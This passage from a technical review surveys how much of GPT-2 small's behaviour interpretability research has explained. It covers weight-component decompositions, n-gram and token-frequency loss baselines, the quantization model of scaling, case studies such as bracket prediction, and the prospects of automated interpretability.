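Training keeps the leftover matrix **Δ** small. A separate network estimates each component's importance at each token, from 0 to 1, and training pushes for as few important components as possible. The method then checks whether the model's output stays the same when the unimportant components are partly or fully removed, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an adversarial search looks for others that do as much damage as possible.

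This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into many near-duplicates and marked only one as important, the adversary could leave them all on, and their combined output would be far too large. In the experiments, allowing up to four times as many components hardly changed the number the decomposition used, whereas with transcoders on the same model, a larger dictionary led to more live features.

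Goodfire trained its own transformer, with four layers and 67 million parameters, rather than using GPT-2 small. Its residual stream and MLP layers have the same width as GPT-2 small's, but it encodes position differently and uses a simpler kind of normalization. Braun and colleagues decomposed its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever important and an average of 205 were in use at each token. The table shows the loss without **Δ**, and its last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

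| Components left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These are good results for replacing every weight matrix between the embedding and the output at once, but using only the important components still raises perplexity by about 26%. The adversary can also break the decomposition. After 20 search steps, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and after 160 steps it was 25. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to know how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

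### Weight components in GPT-2 small

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied a related method to GPT-2 small, decomposing only what the model uses on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active components. Two in the first MLP layer were specific to "obe" and "Bryant", and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing these made the right sport much less likely, but the model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete. The first MLP layer may therefore contribute to factual recall as well as to recognising names. But editing a part of the model that doesn't store a fact can still stop the model from recalling it, so this result doesn't establish where the facts are stored.

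In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) studied a different model of about the same size. They found components for completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", then swapped the directions they write. The edited model gave each library the other's abbreviation and behaved almost normally on other text. Training hadn't optimised for such swaps, so this is a stronger test than deleting components.

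In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. They approximated each matrix by a product of two matrices with mostly zero entries, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The method needs little data, and the resulting units are useful for finding small circuits. However, the method doesn't require a unit to have a clear meaning, and the fine-tuned weights no longer exactly match OpenAI's.

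The closest equivalent to Goodfire's work for GPT-2 small is *Weights Read and Write Features*, by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026). They decomposed the model's attention and MLP weights, which they count as 72 matrices, into 442,368 components. They tied each component to a feature of the residual stream and trained the components to reproduce each matrix's output directly, without the adversary. They also tried Goodfire's method on one matrix in the first MLP layer. A language model was asked to pick the odd one out among five passages, four of which activated the same component. It was right 68% of the time with their components and 37% with those from Goodfire's method, compared with 20% for guessing. Ignoring low importance values raised the score for Goodfire's method to 53%.

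Cao and colleagues then traced the name circuit through individual components, using the prompt about Mary and John. Removing one pair of query and key components from L8H6 greatly reduced its attention to the second "John". In L4H11, the attention from "went" to "John" came partly from components that fire on every token after the first and partly from components for names and for words that follow a name. Removing the name-related components changed this attention most, so this very regular previous-token head may depend on more than position, at least on this prompt.

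The components are still too coarse to explain the whole circuit. In the name mover L9H6, the most important ones distinguish female names from male ones, and none is specific to "Mary". They could help the model choose Mary over John, but not over another woman, although earlier tests showed that the head copies particular names. Cao and colleagues also found many components for words that follow a name, but only a few mattered, and they suspect that some are split features. They don't report the loss on ordinary text when all the components replace GPT-2 small's weights, so it is unknown how much of the model's ability the decomposition preserves.

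## How much of the loss known mechanisms account for

Nobody appears to have published GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text after ablating everything except the mechanisms researchers understand. That loss would be a single measure of how much of the model they have explained. Most studies cover one component or one task. Hayes and colleagues wrote programs to imitate the attention of all 144 heads, but acknowledge that they haven't fully characterised the heads of any model.

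Guessing evenly among GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.82 nats. The model's own loss on OpenWebText is listed as 3.12 on HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Text Generation On Openwebtext*, and was measured as 3.10 in the LayerNorm study and 3.05 in the copy suppression study. The model improves on guessing by about 7.7 nats. A predictor that used only token frequencies would achieve some of that improvement, so an explanation should also be compared with simple predictors.

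### A ladder of simple predictors

After random guessing, the simplest predictor gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. Bigram models, and then longer n-gram models, predict a token from counts of what followed the last one or more tokens in a large corpus. A further step would add copying from earlier in the same text. Nobody seems to have published the losses of these predictors on OpenWebText in GPT-2's tokens, although those of the simpler ones would be easy to calculate.

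Losses from models with other tokenizers are a poor substitute. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the loss on OpenWebText from 3.37 to 3.12 nats.

A rough ladder is possible for the Pile, because Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, report the entropy of its token frequencies and bigrams. These are 2.89 and 2.04 bits per byte, which is how well a table of counts would predict the text that supplied the counts. The conversion is

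nats per token = bits per byte × bytes per token × ln 2

The table assumes that a token covers 3.4 bytes on average. GPT-2 small's loss on the Pile, 2.85 nats, comes from the LayerNorm study.

| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Gain over the row above | Share of the gain since guessing | Share of the gain since token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 10.82 | – | – | – |
| Token frequencies | about 6.8 | 4.0 | 50% | – |
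| Bigrams | about 4.8 | 2.0 | 25% | 51% |
| GPT-2 small | 2.85 | 2.0 | 25% | 49% |

Longer n-grams and copying would come between the last two rows. The shares are approximate because they depend on the number of bytes per token. The last step would be 18% of the gain over guessing with 3 bytes per token, and 35% with 4. Belrose and colleagues also used the Pythia models' tokens, which differ from GPT-2's. The bigram counts come from the Pile itself, while GPT-2 small was trained on WebText, so the comparison favours the bigrams.

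The fraction of the loss improvement that an explanation recovers depends heavily on the baseline. An explanation of the whole model with a loss 0.5 nats higher than the model's on the Pile would recover 94% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing, 87% of its improvement over token frequencies, or 75% of its improvement over bigrams. The explanation's perplexity would be 65% higher than the model's regardless of the baseline.

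In the dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, one participant suggests scoring explanations of GPT-4 by how much of its advantage over GPT-2 they account for. Another replies that this only rescales a score that uses token frequencies as its baseline, so researchers would still have to decide how high a score to require.

### Longer n-grams and copying

It is harder to say how much of the loss longer n-grams account for. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built an n-gram model with no length limit from 360 billion tokens of the Pile. The model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus and counts which tokens followed it there. On new text, it gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences.

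However, the unlimited model gives a probability of zero to any continuation it hasn't seen in that context. One such token makes the average loss infinite, so Liu and colleagues didn't calculate its perplexity. Instead, they mixed its predictions with those of neural models:

*P* = λ*P*(n-gram) + (1 − λ)*P*(neural)

Mixing a large n-gram table with a neural model reduced perplexity by up to 73% compared with the neural model alone, a gain of about 1.3 nats. The table therefore contains information that the neural model lacks. This contradicts the idea of a ladder, in which an n-gram table is simply a weaker version of the full model.

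Copying also overlaps with n-grams. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a two-layer attention model that weights each earlier position by how well the tokens before it match the most recent ones. If *N*ₘ earlier positions have match pattern *m*, and β*ₘ* is the score for that pattern, their total weight is proportional to

*N*ₘ exp(β*ₘ*)

If one matching token scores 2 and two matching tokens score 4, a position with the longer match gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a position with the shorter one. The prediction blends short and long n-gram counts taken from the current text instead of the training data.

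This is a mathematical construction, and GPT-2 small's induction heads may work differently. Still, it shows why the loss reduction from the copying step would depend on where that step sits in the ladder. If a phrase is common in the training data and also occurs earlier in the text, either method can predict its ending, so whichever is added first accounts for the reduction in loss.

### How often n-gram rules match a transformer

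*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) examines how often a transformer's top prediction matches the one given by counts from its training data. The models were a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories and a 1.4-billion-parameter one trained on Wikipedia, not GPT-2.

Each of Nguyen's rules looks at up to seven preceding tokens. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. The probability of a next token *t* is then

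*R*(*t*) = (times the pattern occurs before *t*) / (times the pattern occurs before any token)

In one story, "Roxy loved to" continued with "climb", but the model predicted "play". A rule that matched a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" also predicted "play".

For each prediction, Nguyen chose from 378 distinct rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model agreed on the most likely token.

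| Rule | TinyStories, 160M model | Wikipedia, 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, which uses the longest match it can find | 57% | 44% |
| Best rule without gaps or wildcards | 66% | 53% |
| Best of all the rules | 78% | 65% |

Nguyen's headline figures of 79% and 68% use a slightly different measure of closeness. Only the first row describes a method that could predict the model's output in advance. For the other two rows, Nguyen had to see the model's prediction before choosing a rule.

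Nguyen points out that this kind of choice would match every top prediction if the set had one rule for each vocabulary entry, always predicting that token. The actual rules do better than such a set. On TinyStories, the best rule put an average of 27% of the probability on different tokens from the model, compared with 47% for the fixed rule. The rules worked best for predictions that stayed similar across five training runs, even when the context was rare in the training data.

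No comparable figure seems to exist for GPT-2 small. *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) built n-gram models to imitate a fine-tuned GPT-2, which is a different task. Counting phrases in text generated by GPT-2 worked better than reading n-gram probabilities directly from the model, but GPT-2 predicted better than either.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) included retrained copies of GPT-2 small among its models. It used a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context to predict the log probability that a model gives the word. Early in training, these three measures explained 86–98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then declined but stayed above 50%.

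The early figures are high mostly because the models had learned so little by then. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) likewise found that models first move towards token frequencies, then towards bigrams, and later away from both. The choice of test words also favoured simple predictors. They were all single tokens, which excludes words split into pieces, and their sentences had no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names.

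Explained variance isn't a share of the loss. If a predictor's log probabilities were always 0.5 nats lower than the model's, the two would correlate perfectly, but the predictor's loss would be 0.5 nats higher.

### The same prediction from different mechanisms

Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't show why a particular rule fits a particular prediction. An intervention could test whether the model works in a similar way to a rule. For example, the rule for "loved to" accepts any token in place of "Roxy", so if changing the name changes the model's prediction, the model must be using something the rule ignores. If the prediction stays the same, the model might be using the rule or ignoring the name for another reason.

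Loss is also a poor guide to mechanism. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 lost the name circuit entirely but still wrote fluent text. It kept 87.7% of the performance on the greater-than task, although it has no counterpart to the late layers where GPT-2 small compares the years. Its perplexity was 52% higher, which is a 0.42-nat increase in loss. Nobody could tell from that increase, substantial as it is, that the model had lost one ability and kept most of the other.

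### Why the published percentages can't be added

Researchers have reported high percentages for several mechanisms, but each is a share of a different quantity. The 77% for L10H7 is a share of that head's direct effect on web text. The 87% for the name circuit is a share of the correct name's lead over the other name in sentences built from templates. The 89% for the greater-than circuit is a share of the difference in probability between later and earlier years.

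Even a perfect explanation of the last two tasks might cover very little of the loss on ordinary text, because such sentences are uncommon there. In the vocabulary study, the 2,500 most frequent tokens accounted for about three quarters of the loss on OpenWebText. Explaining most of the loss therefore requires explaining how the model predicts those tokens in all kinds of contexts.

How much a single mechanism explains can also depend on the measure. The participant in the dialogue who guessed that strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss also thought it might explain less than 1% of what happens inside induction heads.

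Percentages wouldn't necessarily add up even with the same text and measure. Suppose that ablating two heads together raises the loss by 0.10 nats. If either head is enough on its own, removing just one doesn't change the loss, so the two single removals add up to 0% of the effect. Restoring one head to a model without either lowers the loss by 0.10 nats, so the two single restorations add up to 200%. If each head is useless without the other, the removals add up to 200% and the restorations to 0%.

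Some components in GPT-2 small can replace each other, and some depend on each other. The backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* can largely replace the name movers, while induction heads depend on previous-token heads. L10H7 also depends on other components, because it would have almost nothing to suppress if everything else were ablated.

Errors can also grow when researchers replace several parts at once. Replacing one MLP layer of GPT-2 medium with Balogh's linear maps added as little as 0.016 nats to the loss, but replacing twelve added 1.24 nats.

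### Measured effects on one scale

Some results can be expressed in nats of loss. If perplexity rises by a fraction *r*, the loss rises by ln(1 + *r*) nats. The table compares these increases with the 7.7-nat difference in loss between guessing and GPT-2 small, although the studies used different texts.

| Change to the model | Rise in loss (nats) | Compared with 7.7 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all heads' outputs with predictions from their average behaviour | 2.36 | 31% |
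| Remove the last MLP layer | 0.15 | 2% |
| Replace a quarter of the attention patterns with programs (average of three models) | 0.15 | 2% |
| Remove LayerNorm's division and fine-tune | 0.067 | 0.9% |
| Remove the 20 named neurons in L11 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Remove the extra positional signal from five early heads | 0.012 | 0.2% |

The rows for removed parts and replaced parts aren't directly comparable, because a small increase in loss from replacing a part is encouraging only if removing the part would have increased the loss much more.

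We can't estimate the effect on the loss of replacing all the heads by multiplying the result for a quarter of them by four, because Hayes and colleagues started with the best-fitting heads.

Goodfire's decomposition of its own four-layer transformer comes closest to a whole-model result. Keeping only the most important weight components raised the loss by 0.31 nats. But nobody has explained what most of those components do, so that figure measures how well the decomposition works, not how much of the model people understand.

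### What a whole-model test would find

How much of GPT-2 small's loss known mechanisms account for depends on what counts as understood. A strict test would count only mechanisms that someone can write down and run in place of the original component on ordinary text. No attention head or MLP layer fully meets that standard. If every head and MLP layer produced a constant output, the prediction could depend only on the current token and its position, so it could do no better than a bigram model, apart from any help from position. Adding a lookup table for the first MLP layer wouldn't change this, because the table would also depend only on the current token.

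By this standard, researchers have explained essentially none of the roughly two nats of loss between a bigram model and the full model. They do know something about how the model achieves this improvement. For example, Gao and colleagues' text patterns for layer 8 go beyond bigrams, but they describe what activates each feature, not how the model computes it.

A more generous test would keep every head with some evidence for its role. Adding the greater-than heads to the earlier tally gives 47 of these. An experimenter could fix the outputs of the other 97 heads at the constant values that increase the loss least, leave the MLP layers intact, and measure the loss on OpenWebText. The result would still depend heavily on the MLP layers, which are mostly unexplained, and on unidentified roles of the 47 heads.

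A useful control would keep 47 random heads instead, with the same number in each layer. If they did almost as well, the heads researchers have studied would be no more important on ordinary text than the rest.

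## Single predictions in ordinary text

A loss averaged over millions of tokens doesn't show why the model made any particular prediction. Many predictions follow common patterns, such as a repeated name, the end of a common phrase or a verb that has to agree with its subject. Others depend on regularities that rarely matter, such as the tendency of a line beginning with "3." to follow one beginning with "2.". Each regularity in this long tail has almost no effect on the average loss, but there may be so many that together they make up much of what the model has learned.

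### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum could be a fact, a skill or a small algorithm. Models learn the most useful ones first, and the *k*-th most useful one helps with a share of predictions

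*p*ₖ ∝ 1/*k*¹⁺ᵅ

Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a loss of about

*L*ₙ ≈ *L*∞ + constant/*n*ᵅ

where *L*∞ is the loss with every quantum learned. The smooth improvement of larger models could therefore be the sum of many small jumps.

The value of α determines how long the tail is. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on a series of Pythia models. With that value, the 1,000 most useful quanta cover only about 46% of predictions, the first million 70%, and the first billion 83%. Halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. Researchers who explained the quanta one at a time, starting with the most useful, would face the same diminishing returns.

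To look for quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues grouped its predictions by their gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on one token, so two predictions that use the same part of the model should have similar gradients. The method works as follows:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length 1.
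3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Divide the tokens into 400 groups with spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups in a table of similarities.

Many of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, and the theory predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

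The experiment used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with GPT-2 small's 85 million. Nobody seems to have repeated it on GPT-2 small. The experiment also covered only easy predictions. Tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common in the Pythia models, but they contributed little to the average loss. Most of the loss came from tokens that the model gave a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000, and the clustering left those out.

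Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that quanta are discrete their riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that such tokens depend on many quanta, but admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Later work is divided. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that split the loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

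Another criticism, made in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), is that the theory treats skills as independent. Michaud had already named this as a main limitation. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained small networks to determine whether certain sets of bits contained an odd number of ones. When the training data included four simple versions of the task, 27 of 40 networks also learned a version that combined all four. Without the simple versions, none of the 40 did. Different skills also often relied on the same neurons. If language models learn this way, a list of separate quanta would leave out how the quanta build on each other.

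### Why a closing bracket follows "Copyright (C"

After "Copyright (C", GPT-2 small gives a closing bracket a probability of 82.3% and every other token less than 1%. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a post on LessWrong, tries to trace this prediction through the model. Its author put a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, set each feature to zero in turn, and recorded how the next layer's features changed. The largest effects formed four chains of features. The author labelled one chain as text inside parentheses, two as words beginning with C, and one as acronyms.

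To test the labels, the author removed each chain on a different prompt that suited it. As a control, the author removed an arbitrary feature from each of the same layers. The table shows the change in the probability of the most likely token, in percentage points.

| Chain | Prompt | Most likely token | Probability | Without the chain | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | A sentence about brackets in Lisp code | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
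| C-words, first chain | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | The same | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The results support the labels for parentheses and acronyms. They give little support to the C-word labels, because the control damaged the "NET" prediction just as much. However, the first C-word chain affected another continuation, "iti", much more than its control did, so it may have some specific role.

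Even with correct labels, none of the chains reaches the token embeddings, so the trace doesn't show how the model gets from an opening bracket to a feature for text inside parentheses. The author suspects that attention heads write the features into the residual stream. For the acronym chain, the heads in the acronym circuit are obvious candidates, and ablating them would show whether they write its features.

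None of the labels is specific to "Copyright (C)", although the model has probably seen this fixed phrase many times. All four tests used other prompts, so they don't show how much of the 82.3% comes from a general rule about brackets and how much from remembering the phrase. Replacing "Copyright" with an unrelated word would be a simple first check.

The chains also aren't enough to produce the prediction. When the author removed every feature except the traced ones, the output became nonsense. Removing the traced features from random web text, where they should be irrelevant, still had small, apparently random effects.

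### The tasks on Nanda's list

Nanda's list of open problems includes several kinds of prediction that occur in ordinary text. The table shows what the list's public tracker records for six of them.

| Task | Example | Work entered |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | The capital of a country | None |
| Memorised strings | A real phone number | None |
| Pronouns | "Lina is a great friend, isn't" | One name, May 2023 |
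| Counting | "three" after a list of three fruits | None |
| Numbered lines | "3" after lines that begin with 1 and 2 | None |
| Closing brackets | The end of a line of code | None |

More work exists than these entries suggest, but much of it is partial. On factual recall, Balogh found few answers in the last MLP layer, and Christensen and Smith disrupted the recall of two facts by suppressing parts of the first MLP layer. Neither study traces a fact from the question to the answer.

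Phone numbers are harder to study because outsiders can't search WebText for them. They would be an extreme case of the long tail. The model could use the general format of phone numbers in many texts, but the digits of a particular number help it predict only that number.

Work on pronouns in GPT-2 small still seems preliminary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces predictions of gendered possessive pronouns and closing brackets, but in Goodfire's own four-layer model. Before explaining how GPT-2 small counts, researchers would have to establish that it can. It might predict "three" because short lists often have three items, so a test would need lists of different lengths.

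The closest work on numbered lines is *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which found circuits in GPT-2 small for continuing numerals, number words and months. Almost all of the numeral circuit is also in the number-word circuit. On months, the model did better with any one of the three circuits alone than with all its components. With only the name circuit intact, the model's score was negative on all three tasks. The tracker also has an undated note from a hackathon project about head L9H1, which helps with several kinds of sequence.

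In a numbered list, the model also has to find the number at the start of the previous item before it can produce the next one. L9H1 could plausibly produce the next number. A candidate for finding the previous one is L0H9, which *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* labels as tracking long-range context such as headlines and sequential lists, but nobody seems to have tested that head on numbered lines.

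### Closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on closing brackets in short lines of Python, such as "print(str(100", which needs two. The tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets in a row, so the model has to choose the right number in a single prediction. GPT-2 small was always right when the answer was one or two brackets and never when it was four.

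Rai and colleagues then checked which of these four tokens each head and neuron promoted most. They counted a component as reliable for a given number of brackets if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time.

| Reliable for | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One number of brackets | 11 | 155 |
| Two numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Three or four numbers | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the model adds up many narrow and noisy contributions, and makes mistakes when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. But a component that always promoted a single bracket would be reliable for one number of brackets and useless for the rest. Some of the components in the first row may therefore not be responding to the brackets in the code at all. The neuron count may also be too low, because the paper lists 9,216 neurons for GPT-2 small, a quarter of the real number.

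The analysis covers only direct effects on the output. An earlier component could count the open brackets and pass the result to many of these heads and neurons, and they would still look like separate mechanisms.

### Unrelated heuristics or shared machinery?

The bracket results fit the view that the long tail consists of many unrelated heuristics. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, another LessWrong post, defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the data, such as a lookup or a true-or-false rule. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

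Others hope to find more general machinery. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* compares the problem to that of a 17th-century scholar looking at a modern car. The scholar would first need to understand the combustion engine, and a description of every plate and cable wouldn't help much. Bushnaq, who was writing about GPT-4, ultimately wants a sketch of Python code that a person could write and that could talk.

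One respondent doubted that an illuminating sketch exists. Another expected a "vast pile of heuristics", except where a problem has a simple exact algorithm, and guessed that a very small story-writing model would translate into tens to hundreds of megabytes of code. One such model in the discussion has 21 million parameters, which take up about 84 megabytes, so the code might be no smaller than the weights.

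A commenter on the heuristics post objected that its hypothesis is unfalsifiable and predicts nothing. The criticism is fair because almost any mechanism could count as a heuristic or a combination of several. The disagreement becomes testable if it is about how much the model's different predictions have in common.

Shared components alone are not enough to show that two tasks use the same mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that about 78% of the heads in two circuits were the same, although one task was about names and the other about the colours of objects. This overlap could reflect a shared mechanism, but Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one of their two methods, ablating a task's own heads and MLP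 layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those of other tasks.

For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so they were much more specific to a task. But they also varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of an example's circuit. This is compatible with both views, since two tasks could share an MLP layer because it does something useful for both or because it contains thousands of separate heuristics.

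A stronger test would change a mechanism in one task and see whether the change carries over to another. For example, an experimenter could edit L9H1 so that the model skipped a number when continuing a series. If it then also skipped a day when listing the days of the week, the two tasks would share a step, whereas the days should not change if the tasks use separate heuristics. Removing the parentheses chain found in "Copyright (C" should also disrupt brackets in Python code if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

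Researchers could judge the tail as a whole by tracing thousands of randomly chosen predictions and counting how many new parts each one needs. If predictions share machinery, the number of new parts per prediction should soon fall. The quantization model predicts a much slower decline: with α at 0.083, tracing ten times as many predictions would still reveal about eight times as many quanta. The result would depend on how the method defines a part. Goodfire's weight components might be a better unit than autoencoder features, which are more prone to splitting.

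## What the gaps show about complete reverse engineering

The gaps in what researchers know about GPT-2 small suggest a pessimistic argument about much larger models:

1. GPT-2 small is a small model, and its weights are public.
2. Skilled people have studied it for years.
3. Most of it is still unexplained.
4. Complete reverse engineering of far larger models is therefore out of reach.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that larger models are at least as hard to explain and that researchers won't get much better tools or much more labour. "Out of reach" could mean impossible with today's methods or impossible ever. GPT-2 small is fairly good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

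### Small by what standard?

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models but far more than any network that researchers have fully explained. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

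ARC's strict standard requires an explanation to estimate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC then measures, in bits, how surprising the explanation itself is, and adds how surprising the accuracy still is given that explanation. The explanation counts as full understanding only if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

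For example, one network with 10 parameters finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC checked the signs and sizes of its parameters (14 bits). It then compared the coefficients that determine the network's answer in four regions (4 bits) and confirmed that they were equal to within one part in 2,048 in two others (22 bits). These 40 bits plausibly match the amount of optimisation that went into the network, and the explanation predicts the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

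ARC's researchers could not completely reverse engineer a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximations get worse for the more complex neurons.

GPT-2 small has about 288,000 times as many parameters as that network, so anyone who accepts ARC's standard should not be surprised by the gaps in our understanding of it. The tiny networks are better evidence for pessimism about complete reverse engineering than GPT-2 small is. But ARC concludes that the field should work on the tiny networks first, because understanding a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can understand billions.

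### How much of the work aimed at the whole model

Most studies of GPT-2 small were not attempts to explain the whole model. Many cover a single task, and others, such as the work on Edge Pruning, use known circuits to test a new method. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) covered only one kind of sentence, yet its team believed it was the largest end-to-end attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model.

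The most direct attempt at full coverage seems to be one person's work, *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, the hand-made analysis of L0's attention heads described earlier. Its author wanted an annotated flow chart of the network, made of parts that a person could understand and that together add up to its behaviour. The author deliberately ignored previous research and avoided studying the model through example texts, because patterns in the texts could be mistaken for patterns in the model. They also thought the whole job might be too much for a person, and hoped the early steps would help someone automate it.

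Nobody appears to have measured how much effort has gone into complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven co-authors say that their team once tried ambitious reverse engineering. They say people often discussed it, but that it is harder to say what happens in practice. ARC thinks ambitious researchers in the field have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, preferring to partially understand very complex ones.

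The second premise is therefore true if "studied" means any research, but doubtful if it means a serious attempt to explain everything. Still, researchers may have made little effort because progress was poor. Redwood Research gave up interpretability after its causal scrubbing results, and Nanda's team says it changed direction partly because it was disappointed with ambitious work. We can't tell how many others stopped for the same reason.

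### Whether researchers had the right tools

Another objection is that GPT-2 small looks messy because researchers divided it into the wrong parts. In the 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, Nanda suggested that superposition might be causing the mess, in which case very good sparse autoencoders could clear it up. One of the sceptics replied that this hope was coherent but needed its own argument. Anyone who relied on it couldn't also cite the existing results as a sign that the field was doing well.

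Two years later, Nanda was less hopeful about autoencoders, which still had a large approximation error that showed no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error wasn't just interference between known features. More recently, researchers have tried to find better components by decomposing the model's weights, but nobody has yet used these methods to explain GPT-2 small as a whole.

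In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons may have been the right units after all. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which developed one of the main methods for decomposing weights. The essay attributes the apparent mess in early models mostly to ordinary architectural flaws and weak interpretability tools, and says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

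If that holds up, it seriously weakens the inference from GPT-2 small to larger models. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if researchers understood most neurons individually, explaining the model would still require running the explanations in place of the neurons and showing that the model works as before.

The objection about tools therefore makes the third premise less informative, because the unexplained parts may be easier to understand using different units of analysis. But researchers disagree about which units to use, and they still only hope to find a better set for GPT-2 small.

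### Automated researchers

Another assumption in the argument is that people have to do the work. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 in API fees, or about 9 cents per head, for a library of 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in GPT-2 small and three other models. At the same price, a program for every neuron in GPT-2 small would cost about $3,300. The programs imitate only the heads' attention patterns, often not very well, but the cost of writing explanations is no longer much of an obstacle for a model of this size.

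More recent systems also test and revise their explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one with two connected loops. In the first, an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart. In the second, an agent writes sets of prompts, maps which ones produce similar activations, and uses the map to look for new features.

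Automated explanations are harder to check than to produce. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an early project in automated explanation, described when neurons fired but not the mechanism that made them fire. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could therefore fail badly on unfamiliar text. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that evaluation methods now have to keep up with the number and complexity of automated explanations.

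In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power. But Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate evaluation, and that they don't yet have tools to evaluate the automated evaluators.
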